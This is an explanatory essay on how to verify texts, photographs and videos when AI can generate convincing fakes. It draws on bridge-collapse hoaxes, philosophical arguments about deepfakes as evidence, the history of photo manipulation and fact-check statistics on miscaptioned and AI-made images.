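# Verifying text, images and recordings when any of them may be synthetic

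## What it means to verify a text, an image or a recording

Verifying an item, such as a letter, news report, photograph, voice message or video, means finding out whether it is what someone presents it as being. The checker may use any means, including examining the item, comparing it with other copies, searching public records, asking the people involved or visiting the place. Historians, archivists, courts and newsrooms have long done this as part of their work. Everyone else now has reason to do it too, because artificial intelligence (AI) systems can produce text, pictures, voices and video that most people cannot tell from the real thing.

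A small case from Australia shows what verification involves. On 16 August 2025, hours after a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in southeast Queensland, a Facebook user wrote that the road between Maryborough and Hervey Bay had closed because "the bridge has come down". The post included a picture of a cleanly snapped road deck hanging into a tree-lined river, but no bridge had fallen.

To verify a stranger's claim from the text alone, a reader has to find out which bridge the stranger means and whether it is still standing. It hardly matters whether the stranger typed the sentence, copied it or had a chatbot write it, because that doesn't change whether the bridge is standing. The reader can also check the road, cause and magnitude given in the sentence. The post gave the magnitude as 5.1, which was wrong, but an honest witness could easily make the same mistake.

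A reader who wants to use the picture as evidence, rather than rely on the stranger's word, needs to know whether a camera took it, which bridge it shows (nothing in the frame gives a name), when it was taken, and whether someone changed it afterwards. Wise (2025) answered most of these questions with one comparison in *Shaky claims about 'collapsed' Qld bridge spread after quake*, a fact check for the news agency AAP. The local council runs a flood webcam at Saltwater Creek Bridge, about eight kilometres north of Maryborough, and its view matched the picture in everything except the fallen deck. Someone had apparently altered a genuine webcam image, probably with AI. The council and a state agency, the Queensland Reconstruction Authority, both confirmed that the bridge was still standing.

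So one webcam was enough to check both the sentence and the picture. Both raise the same question for a driver who only wants to know about the road, but finding out what the picture itself is takes longer.

### Authentic, unaltered, accurate

People use the word "fake" for items that lack authenticity, integrity or accuracy. An item is authentic if it comes from the person, time and process that its signature, caption or sender gives for it. It has integrity if nobody has altered it since some stated moment. It is accurate if what it says or shows is true. The Saltwater Creek picture lacked all three properties, so it doesn't show how they differ.

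Suppose instead that the user had posted, above the same caption, an unaltered news photograph of a bridge that collapsed in another country and another year. The photograph would be authentic as a record of the old collapse and inauthentic as a record of a new one, so authenticity always depends on what somebody claims about the item. Examining the pixels would not reveal that the caption was false. The actual user did something similar a few days later, posting a picture of the same bridge intact, with a caption crediting a construction team from China with restoring it in four days. The picture correctly showed the bridge standing, but the caption was false.

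A document can also be authentic and unaltered but contain a lie, as when an engineer signs a letter assuring the council of an inspection that never took place. *Diplomatics* (Duranti, 1989), an archival scholar's introduction to the study of how documents come into being, gives the example of a genuine birth certificate on which the registry accidentally put the wrong date. Duranti also describes forgeries that recorded the truth. In the Middle Ages, fires and invasions destroyed many charters, and people treated a right as non-existent without the document that recorded it. Owners therefore wrote new charters with the old contents and added counterfeit signatures and seals.

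Integrity is the easiest of these properties to overrate, because a picture made by an image generator this morning has perfect integrity if nobody has edited it since. Duranti (2007), in *The Reliability, Accuracy and Authenticity of Digital Records*, a presentation of an international project on keeping digital records trustworthy, divides authenticity into integrity and the record's identity. The two are worth separating because they require different evidence. Software can show that a file has not changed since a given moment by comparing it with a mathematical fingerprint from that moment, but finding out who made the file, and from what, usually takes testimony or records from outside it. Accuracy, in Duranti's account, depends on the author's competence and on the controls over how people and systems record and transmit the data.

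A checker can establish whether a picture is accurate without ever establishing whether it is authentic. In early December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 tremor shook Lancashire, in northwest England, and a picture spread online that appeared to show major damage to the Carlisle Bridge, which carries the railway through Lancaster. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, halted trains there for about an hour and a half to make safety inspections, delaying 32 passenger and freight services. The bridge was sound, which was all Network Rail needed to know to run trains again. About two weeks later, the picture's precise origin was still unknown and the use of AI was only suspected, according to *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS.

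### Detection is a smaller job than verification

Much of the public advice about synthetic media concerns detection, which means judging from the item alone whether a machine made it. The fact-checking site Lead Stories used detection on a clip of a bridge collapsing in Nepal during the floods of 26 August 2026. Its *Fact Check* (2026) bases the verdict on several visible glitches and on an online tool that rated the clip 100% likely to be AI-generated. That rating doesn't show how often the tool is right, and a reader has no simple way to find out.

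Wise had a detection clue in the Queensland case, since the break in the road deck was implausibly clean, but the verdict rested on evidence from a camera and two public bodies. Detection scores vary by medium and by tool, and even a perfect detector would leave most of the questions unanswered. It would pass the old photograph with the new caption, because no machine made that photograph. It would flag a flood warning that a council officer had drafted with a chatbot, even if every word were correct. If it exposed a clip of a collapse as synthetic, that would remove one piece of evidence for the collapse but would not show that the bridge was still standing.

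A chatbot or an AI search tool can be wrong about where a picture came from, even when its answer feels like verification because it appears to draw on outside sources. *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train*, published by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gives two examples from after an attack on a London-bound train in November 2025. Full Fact ran image searches on stills from fake clips that people were sharing as footage of the attack. One search returned an answer that identified the still as a screenshot from a video of the incident, gave the number of injured passengers, and linked to a news report. The attack and the news report were real, but neither had any bearing on where the still came from. For a still from a second clip, Google's AI overview pointed to 2017 CCTV footage from Bond Street Underground station that looks quite different.

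The verification burden is the time, skill and access a person needs to reach a given degree of confidence in an item. At Saltwater Creek the burden was light for anyone who knew where to look. The council publishes a new camera image every thirty minutes, free to view, and the only skill needed is matching one riverbank to another. The burden was heavier at Lancaster, where the decisive evidence was a safety inspection of a working railway bridge. A lay viewer, meaning someone with no special training or tools for checking media, could not have carried one out.

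The "given degree of confidence" in that definition depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding whether to share the Lancaster picture could have waited an hour for news. Network Rail had to decide whether to send a train over the bridge, and needed more than a strong hunch that the picture was fake. The heaviest burden therefore fell on an organisation that had neither made the picture nor asked for it. The Queensland Reconstruction Authority complained of the same burden, warning that misleading AI images "waste critical resources in emergencies".

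### What generators could make by late 2026

The burden would matter less if fakes were rare or clumsy. By the end of 2026 they were neither.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security threats from generative AI, describes how language models have weakened a familiar defence against email fraud. For decades employers taught staff to recognise fraudulent email by its spelling mistakes, generic greetings and awkward phrasing. Language models make none of these errors unless someone asks for them. A model given a person's published writing can also imitate their style closely enough to impersonate them, and the smaller models from leading companies cost less than a dollar per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

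People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, up from a little over 3 billion in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which announced a model released on 4 November. The quickest setting takes as little as six seconds. For false reports, though, better editing may matter more than speed. The September model, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), renders more natural light and texture and is better at keeping the subjects of a reference photograph intact through several rounds of changes. The Saltwater Creek picture was this kind of edit, made with the weaker tools of 2025, and it combined a real river and bridge with one false element. It took so little effort that a commenter under the Reconstruction Authority's warning replied with a version that had the Pokémon character Snorlax on the wreckage.

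Zhang and colleagues cite a research system, VALL-E, that clones a voice from three seconds of recorded speech. Video generators have added sound over the past year. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) promoted synchronized dialogue as a selling point of the company's new video generator. OpenAI withdrew the product in April 2026, but the feature had spread. By November, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), buyers expected built-in audio, and clips commonly ran for 15 to 30 seconds. Faisal (2026), in *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*, reports on a Chinese model from the last week of November that generates 30 seconds of high-definition footage with speech, sound effects and music in a single pass. It accepts up to ten images, five videos and five audio clips as reference material.

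According to its product page, ElevenLabs' *Creatify Aurora 2.0* turns one photograph and one audio clip into a 1080p video of up to 59 seconds in which the subject blinks, gestures and speaks. With voice cloning, a portrait and a few seconds of someone's speech are enough to make a video of that person appearing to say anything.

One of the three best video models in the gen-ai.news ranking has open weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Zhang and colleagues note that a cloud provider's refusal rules, terms of service and usage logs do not cover a model run on a private computer. No group of companies can therefore promise to label everything that generators produce, however willing they are.

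We know less about how much harm the fakes do than about how good they are. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commission from independent experts, describes the use of AI content for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but finds that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. The three bridge hoaxes are anecdotes, so they can't supply that data.

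### The two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether images are harder for a lay viewer to verify than text. Some argue that they are, because a sentence states a claim the reader can look up, while viewers are persuaded by a picture before anyone has put its claim into words. Others reply that a picture was never proof by itself and, like a sentence, has only ever been as reliable as the people who vouch for it.

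People also disagree about who should do the checking. Some would leave it to viewers, who can learn to leave the item and look elsewhere, as the Fraser Coast council wanted when it pointed residents to its flood camera. Others would rely on signed data that a file can carry about its provenance (its source and history, as Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* defines it) under a scheme such as Content Credentials. Still others would rely on institutions that vouch for material, such as archives, newsrooms and courts. For disasters, the Queensland Reconstruction Authority recommends the local council, the police and the Bureau of Meteorology.

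## Why a picture may be harder to check than a statement

The argument that pictures are harder to check than statements starts from the different ways they become evidence. Someone who reads that a bridge has collapsed is relying on testimony, or someone else's word, which is only as good as that person's honesty and competence. But because testimony is a claim, the reader can search for it, compare it with other accounts and ask who made it first.

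A photograph counts as evidence because a camera recorded a scene. Philosophers call it a trace, meaning a mark that its subject directly causes, like a footprint. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, explain the traditional view that a viewer can infer from an ordinary photograph that a scene existed much as it looks in the picture, just as an onlooker can infer fire from smoke. The inference doesn't depend on what the photographer believed. Had the deck at Saltwater Creek been intact, a camera pointed at it would have recorded an intact deck, even if the photographer wanted people to think it had fallen, whereas the same person could have sketched a fallen one.

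*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) gives an example of how much more weight people put on traces, such as photographs, than on paintings. In a Berlin gallery, Rini saw Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of the Temple of Concordia at Agrigento, in Sicily, and felt that something was wrong with it. Rini had been to Agrigento but couldn't name the fault until a photograph showed that the view in the painting is impossible. Klenze had moved things around for the composition. It would be odd to trust the painting over the photograph.

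A generated picture is like Klenze's painting in this respect, even when it looks exactly like a photograph. Someone who asks a generator for a picture of a collapsed bridge gets one whether or not the bridge is standing, so the picture is no better evidence of a collapse than the person's word. Origin matters less for a written claim, because a reader who learns that a chatbot drafted it can still check it in all the same ways.

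### How fakes devalue genuine videos

The philosopher Don Fallis explains this loss in terms of probability in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021), using fellow philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information. A signal R carries information about a state of affairs S if R is more probable when S holds than when it doesn't, and the amount of information depends on the ratio P(R|S) / P(R|not-S). Deepfakes (realistic videos, made with machine learning, of things that mostly never happened) raise P(R|not-S), because a video of an event can now easily exist when the event did not occur. This lowers the ratio, so videos carry less information.

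Easier faking can make a picture much weaker evidence, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that one small earthquake in a thousand brings down a bridge, and that when a bridge falls, a convincing picture appears online within hours half the time. If faking such a picture takes a skilled person days, one might appear after only one in 100,000 of the earthquakes in which nothing fell. The picture is then 50,000 times as likely to appear when a bridge has fallen as when none has (0.5 / 0.00001), and a viewer who sees it can be about 98% sure that a bridge is down. Now suppose that anyone can make the picture in seconds, and that one appears after one harmless earthquake in a hundred. The ratio drops to 50, and the viewer should be only about 5% sure.

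The genuine photographs in this example have not changed. Fallis makes the point with harmless snakes that have the colouring of venomous coral snakes. The more of them there are, the less a predator can learn from the stripes, although the coral snakes have not changed. Atencia-Linares and Artiga give the example of a video of a politician committing a crime, which has a 0.9 probability of being true before deepfakes and 0.5 after. The odds fall ninefold, from nine to one to even. A viewer who already thought the accusation as likely as not would learn nothing about its truth from the video.

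The argument assumes that viewers can't tell fakes from genuine videos. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, notes that a snake specialist may still be able to tell similar stripes apart, so the loss differs from one audience to another. How often people and software can detect fake pictures, voices and text is a matter for experiment. The argument also assumes that there are enough fakes, or a high enough chance of them. Harris thinks counting existing fakes isn't sufficient. Suppose a politician's opponents are about to fake a video of the politician using a slur when a genuine one turns up. A viewer who believes the genuine video could very easily have been fooled, even if the fake was never made. But the mere ability to make fakes can't be what matters either, since people have always been able to lie in words and still learn a great deal from one another. Harris concludes that the damage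 depends on how probable fakes are in a given environment. A video of a politician's slur is therefore more suspect than one of a politician's platitude, and deepfakes of politicians do little to discredit a video of a friend.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that fakes reduce the information photographs carry, but dispute that the reduction is serious. They argue that signals in nature keep working despite mimics as long as something limits cheating, such as the difficulty of producing a false signal. A weak peacock, for example, can't sustain a large tail. Photography had similar protection because a convincing fake took skill, while a child could take a real picture with a phone. In 2022 a good deepfake still required a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, considerable time and many high-quality recordings of both people involved.

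This part of their reply is outdated, because the generators of late 2026 need almost none of that. The other safeguards they describe still work in some cases. Sellers on eBay and hosts on Airbnb generally share their customers' interest in accurate pictures, and newspapers punish photographers who manipulate theirs. But neither safeguard does much to stop someone from posting fake pictures anonymously on the night of an earthquake.

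Harris extends Fallis's argument to text, since fake news reports reduce the information that genuine reports carry, and fraudulent papers do the same in science. But pictures had more value as evidence to lose. A false "the bridge has come down" has always taken as little effort to type as a true one, so a stranger's sentence was never strong evidence, and language models can't weaken it much.

If deepfakes became cheap and easy to make, Fallis told Axios (*Philosophers tackle deepfakes*, 2019), videos and photographs would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". But a drawing of a fallen bridge isn't harder to check than a sentence about one. Fallis's argument shows that pictures can lose more evidential value than text, but not that they end up with less. That conclusion needs a further premise, either that viewers keep trusting pictures as photographs or that pictures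 take more work to check. The philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor, whom Rini quotes, supports the first premise. He holds that people believe what a photograph shows unless they have a reason to doubt it.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini, a philosopher at York University, worries more that people will stop believing recordings than that they will believe fakes. Most of what anyone knows comes from testimony, and relying on it is reasonable partly because people who lie or get things wrong damage their reputations. Recordings help to make sure that this damage happens. Rini calls this role an "epistemic backstop" (epistemic means "to do with knowledge") and describes two ways recordings play it.

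Rini calls it acute correction when a recording shows that somebody's testimony was false. By 1974 Richard Nixon had denied for months any foreknowledge of the Watergate cover-up, and aides had repeated the denial to the public. Then he handed over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks.

Passive regulation is subtler, and Rini thinks it more important. People who know that a recording might exist have a reason to speak carefully, even if nobody ever plays one. In 2017, Donald Trump hinted that there might be tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. No tapes emerged, but Rini thinks the hint made Comey more believable, because an FBI director who knew what had happened to Nixon would be unlikely to lie about a conversation in the Oval Office.

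Recordings can serve as a backstop only if they have more authority than the testimony they correct, so Rini's argument requires that they give viewers perceptual evidence, closer to seeing an event than to hearing about it. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* describes that view as widely held. Rini then imagines a run of public controversies in which a politician disowns a damaging video as a deepfake, experts argue for days over a blink or a lip movement, and the public divides along party lines. After enough of these, people treat a recording as one more person's word. Recordings can then no longer correct testimony, and speakers who needn't fear them have less reason to be honest. The liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake, is enough to start this process even if nobody believes a fake.

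Rini calls these consequences speculative. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that recordings keep people honest. Rini suspects that false testimony has declined since recording became widespread, but offers no measurement, and limits the claim to public events, since few people expect to be recorded at home. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, replies that social norms were always responsible for part of the effect that Rini credits to recordings.

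Rini's most interesting answer to the objection that testimony has survived decades of Photoshop is that still photographs may already be no more trustworthy than testimony, but video has been available to check them. When a photograph from late 2019 appeared to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist went looking for the video. Video could also be checked against other video. In 2016 a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing the reporter's arm, and the campaign replied that no camera had caught it. Journalists then found two recordings from different angles, which were strong evidence because nobody could have faked two videos of the incident in that time.

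In 2020 it was reasonable to assume that a video could settle doubts about a still image. Convincing video is now quick to make too, so a video settles the matter only if the viewer has some reason to trust its source. The problem also affects text, because checking a written claim often ends with camera footage. The Queensland flood webcam was worth trusting because a known body runs it at a known place.

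### Checking the words and checking the picture

A real collapse is a fairer comparison than a hoax, because an honest witness deserves to be believed. On 11 June 2026 a lorry hit a railway bridge in Warwickshire. A reader who had seen only the sentence "a lorry has hit a railway bridge near Nuneaton" could have searched for those words and found the operator's notice, Network Rail's *Passenger travel update following serious bridge collision between Rugby and Nuneaton* (2026). It put the bridge in Bedworth and described it as seriously damaged and closed to trains. Highways News (2026) described a partial collapse of the bridge, which it placed on Marston Lane in Whitestone, Nuneaton. It also relayed a post from the train company and a traffic firm's report of which stretch of road had closed.

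The accounts disagree a little, but the reader can see exactly where, and a map shows that Bedworth and Nuneaton are neighbours. The reader can also easily work out who would know, since Network Rail owns the railway. All this takes a few minutes and no skill beyond reading.

Network Rail published a photograph of the damage with its notice. If a passer-by had instead posted it minutes after the crash, with no caption, a viewer would have to turn the picture into claims before searching, such as that it shows a railway bridge in a particular place, as it looked at a particular time. A search for "damaged railway bridge" would return years of bridge strikes. If the frame includes a sign or distinctive building, that might narrow the search, provided the viewer notices it and knows how to use it. A caption naming the place would make the search easy, but the viewer would then be checking the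 caption rather than the picture itself.

The usual advice at this stage is to run a reverse image search, which compares a picture with those in a search engine's index. It is good at catching old photographs with new captions, because the earlier copy is in the index, often with a date and a correct description. But a genuine photograph taken a few minutes ago has no earlier copy, and neither does a picture generated a few minutes ago. In both cases the search finds nothing, or only similar-looking bridges. In Fallis's terms, the probability of "no match" is about the same for a new photograph as for a new fake, so the ratio is close to one and the viewer learns almost nothing about which it is. An edited picture can be an exception if the search finds the original online.

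A text search can also find nothing useful. Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025) reports that Network Rail became aware of the Carlisle Bridge picture at 00:30 on the night of the Lancashire tremor. A search for "Lancaster bridge damaged" at that time would hardly have settled anything. But a written claim becomes easier to check as the hours pass and people who know the place begin to write about it. Waiting helps less with a picture, because later copies lead back at best to the first post, and the viewer still has to find out where the first poster got it.

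The most useful next step is to find a trusted view of the same place, as the Queensland webcam showed, but viewers can do this only after identifying the place. In the Lancaster case, a BBC journalist ran the picture through an AI chatbot, which identified spots that may have been manipulated, according to GDN Online. A BBC reporter also went to the bridge, which most people who saw the picture could not do, especially at half past midnight.

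Confirming an event doesn't confirm the picture of it. Once Network Rail says that the Bedworth bridge is damaged, a written statement saying so needs no further checking, but the passer-by's photograph might still show more damage than there was, or a car that was never there. A photograph used to be valuable because it was evidence for thousands of details at once, most of which nobody would think to put into words. If viewers can't rely on it to be a record of what was in front of the camera, they need to check each detail that matters separately.

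A small alteration to a real photograph can be hard to catch because the rest of the picture is accurate. Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust* (2026) reports that the White House shared a picture of a protester arrested in Minneapolis that had been digitally altered to add tears and darken the protester's skin. The arrest was real and the account was official, so checking either would not have exposed the changes. Henk van Ess, who trains investigators, told the Columbia Journalism Review in *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* that such hybrids are the hardest fakes to spot. Van Ess gives the example of a genuine photograph of an atrocity in which someone changes only the badge on a soldier's uniform, the one per cent of the picture that identifies the culprit.

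Professionals also struggle to verify genuine pictures. Imogen Piper, who does visual forensics for the Washington Post, told CJR that proving to people that something is real worries her more than proving that something is synthetic. Alison Killing of the Financial Times said that investigators could once compare large numbers of videos of the same incident, in Syria and Ukraine for example, but that the supply dropped dramatically in Gaza and Iran. Malachy Browne of the New York Times said investigators need the original footage because copying can change a video's frame rate, which may cause them to miss a detonation. A guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network tells reporters to save newsworthy video immediately in its original form. It also describes a team that followed someone by his haircut through several clips, lost sight of him for a few frames, and held back from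 a firm conclusion. A person scrolling on a phone has only a compressed copy, with no other angles and no editor to ask about missing frames.

Searching for a sentence is still free, but checking a picture can be expensive. Manisha Ganguly of the Guardian told CJR that this kind of work once took a laptop, a phone and maybe a camera, and now takes very expensive software.

### Texts whose value depends on who wrote them

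The example of text in this comparison has so far been a claim about a bridge, which makes text seem easier to check than it often is. A lot of writing is valuable mainly because a particular person produced it in a particular way.

A reader can't look up a hotel review's claim that the room was quiet, and the only reason to believe it is that somebody slept there. If a machine wrote the review on the hotel's behalf, the claim might still be true, but the reader would have no evidence for it. Reviews lack the outside checks that made testimony look easy to verify. Harris's fake people, the trolls and bots that post under invented identities, do similar damage on a larger scale, because a reader may mistake a hundred accounts for a hundred witnesses.

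A personal letter is a purer case, because someone who receives a letter of condolence cares that a friend sat down and wrote it and doesn't check whether its statements are true. Floridi (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes and a Future of Ectypes*, uses the word "ectype" for a copy with a genuine link to its source, like the impression that a seal leaves in wax. Digital tools can break this link in two ways. A letter may match a dead poet's style perfectly though the poet never wrote it. A condolence letter drafted by a chatbot and sent by a friend does come from the friend, but the friend didn't write it in the way the reader assumes.

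An application statement is almost a trace in the photographic sense. The admissions officer reads it to see how the applicant thinks and writes, much as one looks at a footprint to learn about a foot. A fluent page used to take ability and effort, so it was evidence of both, just as a convincing photograph was evidence of a scene. A language model can produce a fluent page without the applicant's ability or effort, so Fallis's ratio falls for the statement as it did for the video. An officer can check the applicant's dates and qualifications, but can't find out by searching who wrote the sentences.

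People consult some items for what they claim and treat others as evidence because of how they were produced. Photographs are mostly the second kind, as are reviews, personal letters and application statements. Images are harder to check overall because most of the text that strangers send one another about public events consists of claims that a reader can check elsewhere. Text whose claims can't be checked elsewhere is nearly as hard to verify as a picture.

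### Documents that arrive as pictures

A photographed receipt is both an image and a text. Someone handling an expense claim can check that the shop exists, that it was open that day, that the prices are plausible and that the sum is right. These checks catch careless forgers, but they don't answer the main question, which is whether the till printed this receipt for this purchase. The photograph was supposed to answer that by recording a real piece of paper. It no longer does, because image generators, which used to garble lettering, now print it cleanly.

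A receipt is easier to check than a photograph of a bridge because somebody else keeps a record of the same fact. The shop has its sales log, and the bank has a record of the card payment. A seller whose buyer sends a screenshot of a completed transfer can check the account instead of studying the screenshot. Someone who sees a screenshot of a politician's post can look for the post, although its absence proves little if the politician might have deleted it.

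How much this helps depends on whether the checker can see the records. The seller can see the account in seconds, but an expenses clerk generally can't see a restaurant's sales log, and the restaurant has little reason to search it for a stranger.

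## The view that pictures were never proof by themselves

A photographer, a picture desk and an editor all handle a newspaper photograph before it is printed, and any of them could make it misleading. The philosopher Habgood-Coote thinks that trust in photographs has always been trust in people like these and in the rules they work by. If so, pictures never had the power to prove anything by themselves, and AI can't have taken it away. Trusting a picture is then much like trusting a sentence, because both depend on the people who produce them.

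### The people behind the camera

Habgood-Coote argues mainly against Rini, who thinks that watching a video used to be close to seeing the event, and that deepfakes reduce it to taking somebody's word. A third possibility is that we rely on videos as we rely on thermometers, by depending on the people who design, calibrate and maintain them rather than on any particular person. The philosopher Sandy Goldberg calls this diffuse reliance. People also rely on others in this way when they reason that a rumour must be false because they would have heard by now if it were true.

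On this account, a photograph is good evidence when the people who take, edit and publish such photographs mostly follow sound rules. Dominic Lopes, another philosopher, points out that newsrooms switched from film to digital cameras, which made manipulation easier, and no catastrophe followed. Lopes thinks this is because professions that use photographs as evidence punish people who manipulate them.

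The same reasoning weakens Fallis's remark that video could become no better as evidence than a drawing. Archaeologists draw the objects they dig up and ornithologists draw birds, and their colleagues learn from the drawings because both fields have rules for making them. A drawing made carefully under such rules may be better evidence than a photograph from a careless profession.

A deceptive deepfake breaks the rules for making and sharing videos, but people were already breaking them by cutting videos misleadingly, changing their speed and presenting them out of context. Habgood-Coote therefore expects deepfakes to bring a "quantitative downgrade" in what viewers can learn from video, but no change in the kind of knowledge it gives. Habgood-Coote adds in a footnote that even if video became another form of testimony, this might not be a disaster, since people can check witnesses against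 one another.

### Faking before computers

Someone could accept all this and still think deepfakes break the rules so badly that nobody can rely on video any more. Habgood-Coote replies that, by that standard, nobody could have learned anything from photographs for much of their history.

Early cameras could not easily capture land and sky in one exposure, so many photographers combined two negatives, and some used the same sky in several pictures. William Mumler sold "spirit photographs", made by exposing a plate more than once, as real pictures of ghosts. After Mumler's trial in 1869, a column in the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?"

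Two years later, the portrait photographer Eugène Appert faked photographs of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that had just fallen. He photographed the streets, posed actors separately, replaced their heads with those of real Communards, and painted over the joins. One caption places a massacre at half past four on 26 May 1871. The pictures sold widely as prints and postcards, and in the 1930s a historian still took them for real photographs of staged events.

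Faking was also routine in journalism. Some supposed footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898 showed toy boats. That year the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody "fakes". In the 1920s the New York Evening Graphic was still illustrating scandals with staged and composite pictures.

Habgood-Coote draws on the historian Andie Tucher to explain how this changed. Journalists in the 1880s used "fake" as a neutral word for enlivening a story with invented details. By the late 1890s, reporters had built a professional identity around facts, and the word had become an insult. News photographers then used it against colleagues who manipulated pictures. Manipulation was less common after the 1930s, which Habgood-Coote attributes at least as much to changed habits as to changed equipment.

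This history shows that photography was never free of fakes. It is weaker evidence that photographs stay useful when fakes are common, because nobody measured how much newspaper readers in 1898 learned from the pictures.

People could expose a faked photograph without testing the image itself. A 1937 photograph showed Stalin with Nikolai Yezhov, then head of the Soviet secret police. After Yezhov fell from favour, a retoucher airbrushed him out of the official version. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) prints the two versions side by side, and the removal is obvious. A viewer who had only the later print would have had little reason to suspect that anyone was missing. The older copy exposed the change, and Yezhov's disgrace explained the state's motive. Scholars also catch alterations to texts by comparing copies.

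### Real pictures with false captions

Much visual misinformation uses unaltered pictures in a false context. AMMeBa is a dataset that researchers at Google built with several fact-checking organisations. Between 2021 and 2023, its 83 trained raters went through 135,838 English-language fact checks and recorded how false claims used images. Pictures with a false context outnumbered altered or generated ones for as long as there were enough data to compare. One picture, supposedly of a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya, showed the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore. Another was meant to prove what petrol cost, but the price display was in test mode. AI images were rare until the spring of 2023, but by the end of that year they were nearly as common as Photoshop-style edits.

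*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives the best recent count. It covers about 152,000 entries, up to January 2026, from Community Notes, where X users write corrections to posts they think are misleading.

| What was wrong | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Real, with a false caption or context | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

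No test of the pixels can catch the cases in the top row. When Chrysidis and colleagues later tested detection software, they even used miscaptioned pictures as their examples of authentic images.

These percentages are rough. Software sorted the entries, although it agreed with human labels for 87% to 95% of a checked sample, depending on the category. For at least about two-thirds of the posts, raters never reached agreement on any note, so an entry often means only that one volunteer thought a post misleading. The table also pools several years, and the collection has 1,524 AI-generated images from 2023 but 5,520 from 2025, so the current AI share is almost certainly higher than 16%.

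Professional fact-checkers report different shares of AI content in their work. In December 2025, members of the European Digital Media Observatory's network wrote 1,605 articles, and 252 of them (16%) concerned AI content, which was a record according to EDMO (2026). EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) puts the share for September 2026 at 15%, so in Europe it has roughly levelled off. In Britain, Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. In November 2024 the charity suspected AI in only four of its published checks, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

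A few counts now put AI ahead of old or out-of-context media. In ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report*, the shares are 31% and 28% of 2,189 claims from 2026. But the site appears to sort claims by machine, it includes written claims, and 883 of the claims come from January. Most researchers still treat the miscaptioned picture as the main problem. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, a paper from September 2026, calls it the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle.

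### Does this make a picture as easy to check as a sentence?

A lay viewer can often check a miscaptioned picture, because the false part is a sentence. If a caption says that a famous building is a hotel in Nakuru, the viewer can search for hotels there, and a reverse image search should quickly find other copies of the picture. Dufour and colleagues found that in most pictures with a false context, the false words were printed on the image itself, so the claim spread with the picture. People who worry only about image generators overlook miscaptioning, which has been a larger problem.

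Even when the event in a caption is real, as with the Bedworth bridge, confirming the event doesn't confirm the picture. An old photograph of a worse collapse would pass the same check.

Even on X, where many volunteers look at the same post, people find it harder to agree about captions than about AI fakes. Chrysidis and colleagues found that raters settled on at least one note for 36% of posts with AI-generated videos, against about 30% of posts with miscaptioned ones. A context check can also discredit a true picture. The German broadcaster DW describes how Grok, the chatbot on X, misidentified a current photograph from Gaza as an old one from Iraq. Such mistakes sound plausible because old pictures with new captions are so common.

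The bigger difficulty is that the rules of news photography protect only viewers who know that a picture came from a newsroom. A copy in a group chat may arrive without the newspaper's name or any sign of what rules its maker followed. Sentences also lose their sources as people repeat them, but readers can usually find another account of the same event, while a second recording of the same scene is seldom available.

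Habgood-Coote's argument shows that pictures and sentences both depend on sources, but neither it nor the evidence about captions shows that a lay viewer can find and judge those sources equally easily for both.

Crippen argues in *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* that the harm deepfakes do depends heavily on people's belief that photographs capture actual events, which offers a way to defend the stronger claim. If viewers gave up that belief, a stranger's picture would mislead them no more than a stranger's rumour. But pictures would then be as weak as rumours, and no easier to verify than they are now.

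### When anyone can make the picture they need

To miscaption a photograph, someone has to find an existing one that roughly fits the false claim. This is easy for a flood or a riot but much harder for a named person on a particular day. Generators remove this limit by making a picture to fit the claim. The fakes EDMO recorded in September 2026 included a crowd of Indians arriving at Zagreb Airport, a fully veiled woman accompanying Saudi Arabia's crown prince on a state visit to France, and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, wearing a Palestinian flag at the United Nations. Each was made for a particular dispute, and an archive of old photographs would be unlikely to contain a substitute.

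These fakes also can't be exposed by comparison with an earlier version, as the Yezhov picture was, because a wholly generated image has none. Dufour and colleagues found that fact-checkers produced an unaltered original less and less often, with an especially clear drop in 2023, and suggest that AI images explain part of the decline.

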